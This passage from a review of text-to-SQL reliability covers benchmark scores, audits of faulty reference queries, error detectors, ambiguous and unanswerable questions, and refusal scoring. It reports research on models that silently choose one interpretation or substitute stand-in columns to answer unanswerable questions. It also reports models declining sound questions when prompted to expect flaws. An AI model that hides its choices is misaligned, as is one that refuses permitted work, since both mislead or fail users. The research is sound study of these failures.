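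High scores on Spider misled at least one company. In InfoQ's *从AI 取数到智能分析* (2026), an engineer recalls that the team began work in 2024 confident because of published accuracies of 85% to 91%. Its first system searched about a million tables and had the model write the SQL in one step. On an internal test of some fifty questions, fewer than 40% of the queries gave the right result. Only 50% to 60% were valid SQL, and some of those ran but used the wrong business logic. At about the same time, GPT-4o scored only around 10% on Spider 2.0.

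Models have improved a great deal since then. In June 2026, Chen and colleagues reported that GPT-5.5 got 62% of its attempts right on 113 Spider 2.0-Snow questions and 56% on the other 434. Adding their rules and hints raised the score on the 113 to 79%, but the system had learned the hints from the reference queries for those same questions. On the 434 it had not seen, the score rose from 56% to 58%. Hints about Snowflake's syntax carried over to new questions, but hints about meaning mostly did not. A company that corrects its system's mistakes can therefore expect the most benefit on questions like those it has corrected.

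On ESQ-Bench, also in June, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 65% of 550 questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 56%. Claude's score fell from 87% on databases with ten tables to 65% on those with about fifty and 55% on those with about 170. The databases are artificial, but the decline fits the common complaint that systems do worse on real company data than on benchmarks. In 2025, Klopfenstein and colleagues put the best score on BIRD's public development questions at 76.1%. Today's models would probably do better on all three benchmarks, because models have improved quickly at other data-analysis tasks.

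### Errors in the reference queries

All these scores depend on the reference queries, and many of those are wrong. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) audited two benchmarks. An AI agent examined each question and its reference query, running up to 30 rounds of checks on the database. Two of the four researchers then independently reviewed every case it flagged, and all four discussed any disagreement. Finally, they looked for the same mistakes in other questions about the same databases, and for the BIRD benchmark they added errors from an earlier audit.

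They found faults in 263 of 498 questions (52.8%) from BIRD Mini-Dev, a subset of BIRD's development questions, and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions with public reference queries (62.8%). The most common cause in both was a misunderstanding of the data or the schema. Some examples:

- A BIRD query about enrolment in grades 1 to 12 used a column that also includes kindergarten.
- A query about Formula 1 drivers who finished a race left out those who finished one or more laps behind the leader.
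- A Snowflake query swapped latitude and longitude, so it searched the wrong part of the world.
- Four Snowflake queries used operations that repeated rows, such as joins, and then failed to remove the duplicates.

The duplicates come from the same fan trap as in the shop example, but here experts wrote the queries as the correct answers. Two people wrote each BIRD query independently, and an expert reviewed the result. All the faulty queries ran, so nothing drew attention to them.

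The rates overstate the share of wrong queries because Jin and colleagues also count faults in the question, such as ambiguity or an unstated requirement for the answer's format. When they corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD questions, 48 needed some change and 41 needed a change to the SQL. The audit of Spider 2.0-Snow also used the August 2025 versions of the reference queries, which the benchmark's maintainers revised that October. In the release that Chen and colleagues used, 7 of 120 official queries still did not return the official result.

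Jin and colleagues then ran 16 open-source systems on both the original and the corrected sample. Score changes ranged from −4 to +19 points, and 12 of the systems improved. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first, while the previous leader, Contextual-SQL, fell to seventh. In twelve cases where CHESS gained credit, the researchers had changed only the reference query, and in eleven of these CHESS's original answer had been correct. Several of the replaced reference queries counted the same item more than once because the annotators had left out `DISTINCT`. Another system, SFT CodeS, lost credit on two such questions because it had made the same mistake.

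With 100 questions, a difference of a few points can move a system several places. Still, the original sample ranked the systems much as BIRD's full development set did (a correlation of 0.85, where 1 means identical order), while the rankings before and after correction were only weakly related (0.32). A buyer who chose a system by its original rank could easily have picked the wrong one.

BIRD's scoring fails some correct answers and passes some wrong ones, so an accuracy of 76% does not mean that a system answered 24% of questions wrongly. Klopfenstein and colleagues note that CSC-SQL and at least eight of the nine other systems disagreed with the reference on 294 questions. If the reference is wrong in those cases, even a perfect system would score only a little over 80%. Some of the results marked wrong in the table of GPT-5.5 and GPT-4o queries above may also be correct. Large differences,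 such as the gap between 10% and 56% on Spider 2.0, are still informative, but differences of a few points are not.

### Which errors remain, and how well software finds them

Companies have no reference queries for their employees' new questions, so they need other ways to find silent errors. *SQLens* (Gong, Lei and colleagues, 2025) sorts the causes of these errors into three groups: the question is ambiguous, the database contains several similar tables or columns, or the model misreads a question and schema that are both clear.

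One of their examples, from BIRD, contains several errors. The question asks how many clients of a bank's Jesenik branch were women, and the right answer is 26. The generated query returned 0 because it spelled the branch's name without the capital letter and searched for "Female" where the database has "F". With both errors corrected, it would have returned 23, because it also matched client numbers with account numbers, which are unrelated. Someone who saw 0 might suspect a mistake, but 23 is close enough to 26 to look right.

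Gong and colleagues built a detector, SQLens, from 14 warning signals. Nine come from the database and need no language model. They include a condition that matches no rows, a join between columns that have no valid link, and a join that uses more tables than necessary. The other five come from a language model that compares the query with the question and any background information. No single signal is reliable, so SQLens estimates how far to trust each one from the way they agree and disagree. It uses these estimates to label each query as probably right or probably wrong, then trains a classifier on the labels, so it needs no correct answers.

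The researchers tested SQLens on BIRD questions with four text-to-SQL systems, all using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and compared it with asking the model whether its query was right. Precision is the share of flagged queries that were wrong, recall is the share of wrong queries that the method flagged, and F1 combines the two.

| Source of queries | Self-check: precision | Recall | F1 | SQLens: precision | Recall | F1 |
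|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 58% | 10% | 17% | 58% | 49% | 53% |
| DIN-SQL | 87% | 43% | 57% | 82% | 76% | 79% |
| MAC-SQL | 66% | 8% | 14% | 63% | 45% | 53% |
| CHESS | 51% | 16% | 24% | 53% | 45% | 48% |

The model rarely reported a mistake when asked. SQLens found far more, but it did best on DIN-SQL, the least accurate of the four systems, where many errors left obvious traces. A check for abnormal results caught 37% of DIN-SQL's wrong queries with almost no false alarms, but only 13% of those from CHESS, the most accurate system. According to figures that Muraleedharan Nair and colleagues compiled from this study, 490 of the 497 wrong queries from CHESS ran without an error message, compared with 835 of 989 from DIN-SQL. The errors that remain in more accurate systems are thus harder to detect.

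About a third of the CHESS queries that ran were wrong. The published rates imply that about a quarter of the queries SQLens did not flag were also wrong, so a user could not treat the absence of a warning as confirmation. Nearly half of the warnings were false alarms. These figures rely on BIRD's faulty reference queries, so some of the warnings counted as false alarms may have been correct. Newer models may also be better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at evaluating their own output.

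Correcting an error is harder than flagging it. When the researchers asked the model to debug the queries from the basic prompt without telling it what was wrong, it fixed 22 and broke 21 correct ones. With specific warnings from SQLens, it fixed 66 and broke 16. This raised accuracy from 59.1% to 62.5%, but for CHESS the gain was less than two points. The full procedure also takes time, and Gong and colleagues intend it for checking queries afterwards, not while a user waits.

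SQLHD, another detector, uses metamorphic testing, a software engineering technique for cases where nobody knows the correct output. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, then checks whether the output changes that way. In the shop, for example, a tester could add a March order of 50 with no refund to a copy of the database. Net revenue should rise by exactly 50, whatever it was before. The faulty join that returned 175 leaves out orders without refunds, so it would still return 175 and fail the test. But a query that computed gross revenue by mistake would pass, because its result would also rise by 50, from 360 to 410.

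## Ambiguous questions

No test of the SQL can show that 360 is the wrong figure for March revenue, because it is the right figure for a manager who wants gross revenue. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) uses the term "silent choice" for cases where a system picks one interpretation of an ambiguous question without telling the user.

### Ambiguity in the schema, the wording and the calculation

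A question is ambiguous if it has two or more reasonable interpretations that return different results. *ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this with a function *f*(*q*, *D*, *K*), which gives the set of queries that correctly answer question *q* on database *D*, given background knowledge *K*, such as a company's list of definitions. Two queries count as one if they return the same result whatever the database contains. The question is unanswerable if the set is empty, clear if it holds one query, and ambiguous if it holds two or more. Adding a written rule to *K* that "revenue" means net revenue would therefore make the manager's question clear without changing its wording.

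An ambiguity can be harmless for a while. The shop's only April order was for 90 and had no refund, so gross and net revenue for April are both 90. If the customer returns the goods next week, the two figures will differ, and a query the manager has saved may start returning the wrong one.

Some ambiguity comes from the schema. A question about the capacity of an arena has two answers if the table has one column for seats and another for standing room. In *Benchmarking and Improving Text-to-SQL Generation under Ambiguity*, Bhaskar, Tomar and colleagues (2023) built AmbiQT, a benchmark of such cases, by altering the databases behind questions from Spider. They replaced a column or table with two whose names were synonyms, copied a column into a second table so that one of two valid queries needed a join, or added a table of ready-made totals and averages.

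A system passes one of AmbiQT's 3,046 tests if its five best guesses include both valid queries. Systems from 2023 rarely did this, because their guesses were mostly small variations on one query. For a question about students' names, where the schema had both `full_name` and `given_name`, three of one model's guesses were slightly different queries using `given_name`, and the other two used columns that did not exist.

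Saparina and Lapata (2024), in *AMBROSIA*, object that AmbiQT's copied tables are unrealistic because they hold the same information twice. A user would get the same figure from either copy, so AmbiQT is a better test of whether a system can produce alternatives than of whether its choice would mislead anyone.

Saparina and Lapata's own benchmark, AMBROSIA, looks for ambiguity in the wording, and its interpretations always return different results. It has 1,277 ambiguous questions of three kinds:

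- **Scope.** "What activities does each gym offer?" may ask for a list for every gym, or only for the activities that all the gyms have in common.
- **Attachment.** In a request for screenwriters and editors on work-for-hire contracts, the condition may apply to both groups or only to the editors.
- **Vagueness.** A question about who issued a bank product may mean the bank, the branch or both.

People wrote the questions, and a language model generated the 846 databases. In 2024 the best model in the test, Llama 3 70B, found every interpretation for only 1.9% of the ambiguous questions. When it gave a valid answer to an attachment question, it applied the condition to both groups 98% of the time.

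Other questions leave the calculation open. Suppose a shop rents out one film at $6 for two days and another at $6 for six days, and someone asks for the average rental price per day. Either of these queries is a reasonable translation:

```sql
SELECT AVG(price / days) FROM films;       -- 2.00
SELECT AVG(price) / AVG(days) FROM films;  -- 1.50
```

The first method works out each film's daily price, $3 and $1, and averages the two. The second divides the average price, $6, by the average rental period, four days, which gives long rentals more weight. In a sample database that Xu, Lin and Ma use, the choice of method changes the ranking. Films rated G cost more per day than those rated PG or R by the first method (0.668 against 0.642 and 0.662), but less by the second (0.597 against 0.600 and 0.616).

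The level of averaging is one of several choices that a question can leave open without any odd wording. These examples also come from Xu, Lin and Ma:

| Choice | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | Who is the tallest superhero? | One hero, or both of the two who share the greatest height |
| Counting unit | How many banned cards have a white border? | 258 rows, or 89 different cards |
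| Missing values | How many friends does each student have? | Students with no recorded friends appear with a 0, or not at all |
| Cutoff | What is the average of the larger invoices, with 3.98 as the cutoff? | Invoices of exactly 3.98 count, or they do not |

Such choices can matter a great deal. Xu, Lin and Ma cite an influential study that linked high public debt to slow growth. The study averaged growth for each country and weighted these averages equally, whether they covered one year of high debt or many. After other economists corrected the data and weighted every year equally, growth in the high-debt countries came to 2.2% a year instead of −0.1%.

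### Models that can compute both interpretations but return one

A system that returns only one interpretation may be unable to compute the other, or may be able to compute it but not report it. Xu, Lin and Ma built a test called SpecBridge to distinguish these cases. Each item is a set of three requests that differ in a single phrase. For the rental example, one request asks for the average of each film's daily price, another for the average price divided by the average duration, and the third, the open request, for the "average rental price per day". A model that answers both specific requests correctly can compute both interpretations, so if it returns only one for the open request, it has failed to report the other.

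The researchers took the choices from BIRD and Spider questions that a model got wrong but answered correctly when given an exact description of the reference query. The wording had caused these failures, sometimes by leaving a choice open. The researchers then generated new queries on 12 databases, changed one step of each to create a second interpretation, and had Claude Opus 5.5 write the three requests. Automatic checks left 307 sets, and two of the researchers kept the 232 in which a reasonable analyst could mean either interpretation. The results cover 204 of these because the team dropped types of choice on which existing reference queries almost never differ.

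They tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The prompt told each model to state any important assumption that the request did not settle and to write SQL for other interpretations. The models answered the specific requests correctly in 80% to 98% of sets. Among the sets where a model could compute both interpretations, it returned both for the open request this often:

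| Model | Returned both |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 58% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15% |

The models mentioned the choice in 38% to 70% of the 204 sets. Most of the misses were failures to report an interpretation that the model could compute. In 72% to 94% of the sets where a model left out an interpretation, it computed that interpretation correctly when the researchers asked for it alone. The models were also rarely too cautious, and none called the choice open on more than one of 204 specific requests.

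Ties were the hardest. No model returned both interpretations for more than one tie set, although Claude Sonnet 5.5 could compute both in 22 of them. Nothing in a request for the top ten products suggests that the tenth and eleventh might have equal sales, and `LIMIT 10` silently drops the eleventh. Cutoffs were much easier, probably because the word "cutoff" without "above" or "at least" makes it easy to notice that the question doesn't specify whether to include the cutoff value.

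These rates do not show how often everyday questions lead to silent choices, because the researchers built the sets around choices that had already caused model errors. But the prompt invited alternatives, so the same models may well report fewer in a product without that instruction.

A user who doubts a figure might repeat the question or put it to another model. If the answers agree, that is only weak evidence that the first one interpreted the question as the user intended. When Xu, Lin and Ma had a model write five SQL queries for each of 55 open requests, the five queries covered both interpretations for at most 14 requests. Different models also tend to choose the same interpretation. Sullutrone and colleagues tested ten models on ambiguous questions. On questions where at least five models had a preference, 94% of those models preferred the same interpretation.

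### Correct answers that BIRD marks wrong

A benchmark that accepts only one interpretation of a question cannot detect a silent choice. Xu, Lin and Ma took 664 BIRD questions that left a choice open and edited each reference query to follow the other interpretation. The result changed for 156 of them, about a tenth of BIRD's development questions. For 79 questions, two of the researchers confirmed that the edited query was a valid interpretation. On these, the four models scored 25% against BIRD's own reference queries and 57% when either interpretation counted as right. On 17 questions, including those about the tallest superhero and the white-bordered cards, all four models chose the interpretation that BIRD marks wrong.

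Some of these cases look more like faulty reference queries than ambiguous questions. Few people who ask how many banned cards have a white border want 258, which counts some cards more than once. Jin and colleagues treated similar omissions of `DISTINCT` as errors in their audit of BIRD. If the reference queries are wrong, the models were right on those questions, and the rise from 25% to 57% overstates the effect of ambiguity. The two tied superheroes are a better example of ambiguity, because someone who asks "who is the tallest" could reasonably want one name or everyone of that height.

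### Asking the user or rejecting the question

A system that notices that a question is ambiguous can ask the user which interpretation is right, reject the question, or return every interpretation with its figure. Commercial products mostly ask, reject, or answer with a single interpretation. Xu, Lin and Ma describe three of them from the vendors' documentation, without running the products. Snowflake's Cortex Analyst rejects a question that its classifier marks as ambiguous and suggests alternative questions. Databricks' Genie asks for clarification when the people who set it up have instructed it to, and Microsoft's Fabric data agent relies on similar instructions. When these products do answer, they return one interpretation and state what it is, but don't return the others by default.

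*AMBISQL* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Alibaba that asks users multiple-choice questions. In one example, the user wants to know how many racing drivers were "ranked 2" and born after the end of the Vietnam War. A language model marks both phrases as ambiguous. It then offers two dates for the end of the war, March 29, 1973 and April 30, 1975, and a choice of database columns for the rank. The user can also skip a question or type a different answer. AmbiSQL rewrites the request to include the answers and checks it for further ambiguity before generating SQL. RENDEZVOUS questioned its users in a similar way in the 1970s.

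A clarifying question helps only if it is about the right thing. In *CLARITY*, Sarwar, Moghimifar and colleagues (2026) replaced column names in questions from Spider and BIRD with terms that could refer to several columns. AmbiSQL flagged at least 98.9% of these questions as ambiguous. That rate is not very informative, because all the questions were ambiguous and a system that flagged everything would have scored 100%. AmbiSQL matched the ambiguity to the right columns in only 58% of the Spider questions and 50% of the BIRD ones. For questions with two ambiguous terms, the figures were only 20% and 5%. When a system asks about the wrong phrase, the user spends time answering, and the system still picks a meaning for the ambiguous phrase without telling them.

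Many models do not ask for clarification. Sullutrone and colleagues had ten models talk to simulated users who each had one interpretation in mind. Every ambiguous question appeared twice, with a different intended interpretation each time, so a model that always answered immediately could rarely satisfy more than half of these users. The models classified about half of the ambiguous questions as answerable, and they asked for clarification in only 15% of the conversations about those questions. When the researchers told the models which kind of ambiguity was present, the share rose to 80%.

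The researchers also measured how much asking helped. In all three conditions below, the models knew which kind of ambiguity the question contained. The percentages are the average shares of ambiguous questions for which the final query returned what the simulated user wanted:

| Condition | BIRD databases | Spider databases |
|---|---|---|
| The model must answer immediately | 20% | 25% |
| The model may ask up to three questions | 65% | 79% |
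| The model knows the intended meaning from the start | 72% | 85% |

Most of the remaining gap between the last two rows came from conversations in which the model still did not ask for clarification. When the user gave a relevant reply, models did almost as well as when they had known the meaning from the start. The difference was less than three points on average.

CLARITY's results seem worse. Sarwar and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-5, a complete clarifying dialogue and asked for the final SQL. On Spider questions with one ambiguous column, 73% to 82% of the queries returned the right result. But in ABISS, models given the intended meaning from the start also got only 72% to 85% right, so many of CLARITY's failures are probably ordinary SQL errors. Still, models seem to misapply some clarifications. Accuracy was 79% to 82% when the simulated user gave a fuller reply, such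 as "I mean product names grouped by cities", but 42% to 73% when the reply was short, such as "Product Name". Newer models may handle short replies better.

How a system combines the reply with the original request also affects whether the query is correct. AmbiSQL and Cortex Analyst both rewrite the request. Xu, Lin and Ma compared two common ways of rewriting with the simpler method of keeping the user's words and adding one sentence, such as "Divide the average price by the average duration." The added sentence led to a correct query in 81% of cases, and the rewrites did 8.5 and 10.5 percentage points worse. In the failures they examined, the rewrite had lost the user's choice only 12% of the time and had usually lost something else, such as a formula, an output column or a join. A user who checks only that the new answer reflects their choice would miss these errors.

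### Returning every interpretation

A system that returns all the interpretations saves the user from answering a clarifying question first. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small, four-billion-parameter model to do this. The reward was the share of the correct answers that the model found when the question was ambiguous, and the share of the model's answers that were correct when the question was clear. Superfluous interpretations therefore lowered the reward only on clear questions.

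The trained model found every interpretation for 74% of AMBROSIA's ambiguous test questions. A 235-billion-parameter model given instructions but no such training found them all for 18%. *To RAG or Not to RAG, That Is the Question* reports a similar 73% for another trained system on an extended version of AMBROSIA. Some of this skill carries over to other databases. Saparina and Lapata's model also found both interpretations for 49% of the AmbiQT questions, on which it had not trained. However, about a quarter of its queries for AMBROSIA's clear questions did not return the right result.

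Xu, Lin and Ma's method, Decide-Then-Answer, needs no training. In one call, the model lists the interpretations of the request, each written out in full. If there is only one, the model writes a query for it in a second call. Otherwise it writes a query for each interpretation, up to four, in separate calls. The system then runs all the queries, drops any that fail, and merges identical results. The user sees one answer with the alternatives beside it.

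The researchers compared it with three other methods on 90 ambiguous AMBROSIA questions and 111 open requests of their own. In each cell, the first number is for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the second is for GPT-6 Sol. The last column shows what share of the queries returned for clear AMBROSIA questions were correct.

| Method | AMBROSIA: all interpretations returned (of 90) | Open requests: both returned (of 111) | Correct queries on clear questions |
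|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 9 / 8 | 0 / 0 | 65% / 65% |
| One prompt asking for all interpretations | 26 / 18 | 64 / 47 | 49% / 61% |
| List interpretations, then answer each | 30 / 54 | 10 / 35 | 47% / 44% |
| Decide-Then-Answer | 32 / 37 | 78 / 62 | 63% / 67% |

Xu, Lin and Ma emphasise the gain over a single answer, which is 29 percentage points on AMBROSIA and 63 on their own requests. The second gain is large partly because of how the requests were designed, since one query could not return both interpretations. The prompt that asks for all interpretations is a fairer comparison, and the gain over it on the open requests is about 13 points. Decide-Then-Answer also returned fewer wrong or unnecessary queries on clear questions than that prompt did, but it needed two or three calls per request instead of one.

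In a simulated conversation, Decide-Then-Answer needed 35 to 41 fewer user turns per 100 requests than a system that asked for clarification. But the simulated user always recognised the interpretation it wanted. A manager who has never thought about how to average rental prices may not know whether to pick 2.00 or 1.50, and a well-worded question might make the difference clearer than two figures would. Asking also makes more sense when there are many interpretations. Saparina and Lapata limit their lists to five and suggest clarifying questions when there are more.

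A system must detect that a question is ambiguous before it can reject it, ask the user to clarify it or list the possible interpretations. Even Decide-Then-Answer missed at least one interpretation for more than half of the ambiguous AMBROSIA questions, so a system using any of these remedies may still choose an interpretation without telling the user.

### The interpretation that the query leaves out

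When a question is ambiguous, the SQL gives a reader only part of what they need to judge the figure. A manager who sees `AVG(price / days)` can find out which average the system computed. But the query does not show the alternative, `AVG(price) / AVG(days)`, or the 1.50 it would have returned, so the manager has to think of that alternative without help.

How easy that is depends on the choice. A manager who handles refunds every day is likely to think of them when a revenue query uses only the `orders` table. The query for the tallest superhero is harder to judge:

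```sql
SELECT name FROM superheroes ORDER BY height DESC LIMIT 1;
```

The query sorts the heroes by height and keeps the first. Even a database expert who thinks of ties cannot tell from the query and its one-row result whether two heroes share the greatest height, and would have to run another query to find out.

A plain-language description such as "This averages each film's daily price" is much easier to read than the SQL, but it doesn't tell the reader about the other average either. It is about as reliable as the SQL for showing which interpretation the model used. Xu, Lin and Ma found that when a model stated its interpretation, the statement matched its SQL in 99% to 100% of responses, as judged by another model.

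Supporters of showing the query can reply that the system could display the alternative too. If the answer is "Net revenue in March was 275. Gross revenue was 360," the manager can choose between them without knowing SQL, and can see from the difference of 85 how much the choice matters. This seems to be the best defence of the premise, and NaLIR's users did accept fewer wrong answers when it offered them alternatives. However, the system would then have to show more than the record of a single query. There is also a new risk that users may assume an incomplete list covers every possibility. Xu, Lin and Ma leave for future work the question of how analysts act when a system reports a choice.

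The number of alternatives can also grow quickly. Each SpecBridge test leaves one choice open, but a question about revenue might leave three: gross or net, by order date or payment date, and with or without cancelled orders. That makes eight combinations, too many to list beside every figure. A semantic layer can shorten the list by fixing the company's definition of revenue in advance. The system would then need to display only the choices that depend on the particular request, such as how to treat ties.

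## Questions the data cannot answer, and systems that decline

Some questions, such as the one about March revenue in the northern region, have no correct interpretation for a system to list. A question is unanswerable if no query over the data gives a true answer, and the system should then decline to answer, which is called abstention. But a language model can easily answer a similar question instead.

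### Kinds of unanswerable question

Benchmarks of unanswerable questions for text-to-SQL go back to TriageSQL (2020), which tested whether a system could sort questions by intention before translating any of them. Later benchmarks divide the questions more finely. Dong, Ashok Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *PRACTIQ*, distinguish questions that need a missing column, a missing value, or a link between tables that do not connect. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PremiseSQL*, include contradictory questions and ones that call for outside knowledge or a forecast. These examples come from the two papers, some in shortened form:

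| Kind | Question | Why the data cannot answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing column | What was the nickname of the wrestler who won gold in 1932? | The table has names and medals but no nicknames |
| Missing link | Which student borrowed this book from the library? | Nothing connects the student table to the library tables |
| Value outside the data | What is the home ground of the New York Yankees? | The table of teams does not include the Yankees |
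| False premise | Which episode was both the winner and the loser of the same award in 2017? | No episode can be both |
| Outside knowledge | Which of these films had an Oscar nomination? | The database does not record nominations |
| Not a question about the data | How many tweets are likely to appear next Wednesday? | The table holds only past tweets |

A system can detect a missing column by reading the schema, but it has to search the data to find out that a value is missing. Lin and colleagues asked models "When did Roma host the Olympic Games?" and showed them the schema with a few sample rows, none of which mentioned Rome. Claude Opus 5.5 declined because it did not see the city in the table. The benchmark counts that as a mistake, since the full table might contain Rome and the query would find it. In PRACTIQ, by contrast, the value is missing from the whole table, so the question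 is unanswerable.

The false premise in the table is less dangerous than the other kinds. A query for an episode that both won and lost returns nothing, so the answer "none" is true, but the user may not realise that the question made no sense.

### A nearby column instead of the missing one

One of Lin and colleagues' questions asks how many serious allergies a patient has. The table lists each allergy with a code and a description but does not record how serious it is. ChatGLM-5.1 declined for that reason. GPT-5.4 noted that there was no severity column, then counted all the patient's allergies as "the closest interpretation". Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated the question as answerable and counted the allergies that met this condition:

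```sql
description LIKE '%serious%' OR description LIKE '%severe%'
```

The first query returns too high a number if any of the allergies are mild. The second returns 0 if the descriptions contain only names such as "peanut", even if one of the allergies is life-threatening. GPT-5.4's explanation mentions the problem, but a user who sees only the figure would not know about it.

Models usually make an unanswerable question look answerable through substitutions like these. Lin and colleagues had two models classify 8,000 failures, mostly cases where a model had not recognised the flaw. In 73% of them, the response relied on an assumption that neither the question nor the schema supported, such as a stand-in column or an invented threshold. In fewer than 1%, the response dropped one of the user's conditions. The shop query that ignored the northern region and returned 275 is an example of this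 rarer mistake.

Suppose the shop's `orders` table also recorded which warehouse sent each order, and orders 1 and 3 came from the northern one. A query with the condition `warehouse = 'North'` would return 75 as the net revenue for March. But the northern warehouse may also supply customers in the south. A manager checking the SQL could easily notice a missing condition on region, but would find it harder to notice a condition on the wrong column, because the query still mentions the north where the manager expects it.

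### When the answer is zero

A zero can mislead, as in CO-OP's question about students who failed Logic. If the shop's table covers only March and April, a query counting May orders returns 0. A query for May revenue returns null, SQL's marker for a missing value, which the model may report as "There was no revenue in May." The SQL is correct in both cases, so the user has to know which months the table covers to find the problem. The system could state those months next to the answer.

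Empty results also distort benchmarks. If the reference query returns nothing, a wrong query that also returns nothing counts as correct. Partly for this reason, *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (Somov and Tutubalina, 2025) used a cleaned version of the Spider data, with 231 empty results instead of 1,665.

### How often models answer anyway

PRACTIQ tests whether a model can recognise what is wrong with a question. Dong and colleagues took questions from Spider and altered the databases, for example by deleting the column or value that a question needed. They chose this method because users often do not know what a database contains. This produced 1,101 unanswerable and 701 ambiguous questions, which they mixed with 1,034 answerable ones. Models had to assign each question to one of nine categories, four of them unanswerable, four ambiguous and one answerable.

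The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose the right category 74% of the time, or 77% when the researchers gave it exactly the database values it needed. SQL experts scored 88% on a sample. Most of the other models scored below 60%. These figures do not measure how often the models would have answered an unanswerable question. A model that mistakes a missing column for an ambiguous one has chosen the wrong category, but it would still ask the user for clarification instead of returning a figure. But the prompt defined every category, which made the task easier than noticing the problem unprompted. The models also date from 2024.

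In *PremiseSQL* (October 2026), Lin and colleagues tested 16 newer models and recorded whether they wrote SQL. GPT-5.1 rewrote questions from Spider and BIRD so that each contained one flaw, then a second model and human reviewers, in turn, removed the unsuitable ones. For one type of flaw, the team left the question unchanged and removed part of the schema. The benchmark has 200 questions for each of nine types of flaw, plus the 1,800 sound originals.

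Each model saw every question with three different prompts. The first simply asked for SQL, although the model could leave the query blank. The second warned that the question might contain errors. The third stated that the question was flawed, even when it was not. The averages across the models were:

| Prompt | Flaws noticed | SQL withheld for flawed questions | SQL written for sound questions |
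|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 32% | 18% | 99% |
| Warning of possible errors | 67% | 64% | 90% |
| Statement that the question is flawed | 93% | 94% | 52% |

Partial refusals count as half in the column for withheld SQL, so with the plain request the models declined completely on at most 18% of the flawed questions. They noticed a larger share of the flaws, but often mentioned the flaw and wrote a query anyway, as GPT-5.4 did with the allergies.

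These averages combine unanswerable questions with merely unclear ones, such as "What are all the titles?" for a database of songs and albums. Lin and colleagues report each of the nine types separately for the prompt with the warning. The models noticed the flaw in an average of 35% of questions across the three types that are ambiguous or leave out a detail, and 83% across the six unanswerable types. Among the unanswerable types, they noticed 97% of contradictions and 92% of requests for something the database does not store, such as an actor's email address. They did worst, at 59%, on questions for which the researchers had removed part of the schema.

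The warning also led some models to reject sound questions. DeepSeek V3.2 detected 90% of the flaws but wrote SQL for only 46% of the sound questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview detected 71% and still wrote SQL for nearly all the sound ones. With the third prompt, the largest Qwen3.5 model detected 97% of the flaws but declined almost every sound question. Its high score came from relying on the prompt's claim, which would have looked like excellent judgement if the test had not included sound questions.

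Newer models detected more flaws with the plain request. GPT-5.4 detected 26% and GPT-6.1 Sol 42%, while Claude Opus 4.6 detected 28% and Claude Opus 5.5 detected 49%, the highest rate in the test. But the flaws were artificial, and the models could not query the database before deciding. An agent that can look through the tables may do better, particularly with missing values.

A company can also test its own system. *SQUAB* (Papicchio, Cagliero and Papotti, 2025) describes a program that uses SQL and a language model to generate ambiguous and unanswerable questions for a given database. The program cut the cost of producing tests by up to 99% compared with human work. The generated questions were difficult for the language models tested, and the results differed between public and proprietary data, which is a reason not to rely on public benchmarks alone.

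A refusal is more useful if it gives the reason. Dong and colleagues criticise replies such as "Sorry, I can't answer this question using SQL," because users cannot tell what to ask instead. In their test conversations, the system explains what is missing and the user changes the request. After this exchange, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a correct query in 65% to 77% of the conversations that began with an unanswerable question, compared with 79% for questions answerable from the start.

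### Scoring a refusal

Ordinary execution accuracy gives no credit for either a wrong answer or a refusal, so guessing never lowers a system's score. *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an exam with no penalty for wrong answers.

The reliability score, used with the TrustSQL benchmark and with EHRSQL, a set of questions about hospital records, adds a penalty *c*:

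- +1 for a right answer, or for declining an unanswerable question
- 0 for declining an answerable question
- −*c* for a wrong answer, including any figure given for an unanswerable question

Suppose a company tests two systems on 100 questions, 20 of which are unanswerable. System A answers everything and gets 72 right. System B declines 15 of the unanswerable questions and 15 of the answerable ones, and gets 62 of the other 70 right. The last row shows a system that declines every question.

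| System | Right answers | Wrong answers | Right refusals | Score, *c* = 1 | Score, *c* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 28 | 0 | 44 | −208 |
| B | 62 | 8 | 15 | 69 | −3 |
| Declines everything | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

System B gives ten fewer right answers than A, but it scores higher because it also gives 20 fewer wrong ones. B scores better than a system that declines every question only while *c*, the penalty for a wrong answer relative to the credit for a right one, is below about 7. If *c* is 10, B scores worse.

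The ranking depends on how the score treats refusals. Alrashed and colleagues use a variant that gives 0 for every refusal, whether the question was answerable or not. System B then scores 54 and −18, while A's scores stay the same. Because the right penalty varies from one use to another, they recommend replacing the single score with coverage, the share of questions that the system answers, and the accuracy of those answers. System A has 100% coverage and 72% accuracy, and System B has 70% coverage and 89% accuracy.

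The right penalty for a wrong answer also depends on how often users catch errors. If people who saw the query caught half of the wrong figures before acting on them, wrong answers would do about half as much harm on average, and the system could decline less often. If users catch almost none, the system's refusals are the main protection against wrong figures.

### Confidence thresholds

The score implies a rule for when to answer questions that are known to be answerable. If the system's answer has a probability *p* of being right, answering gains *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average and declining gains 0. The system should therefore answer only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*), which is 50% when *c* is 1 and 91% when *c* is 10.

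The difficulty is estimating *p*. A language model writes SQL in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Somov and Tutubalina measure the uncertainty of a step by its entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

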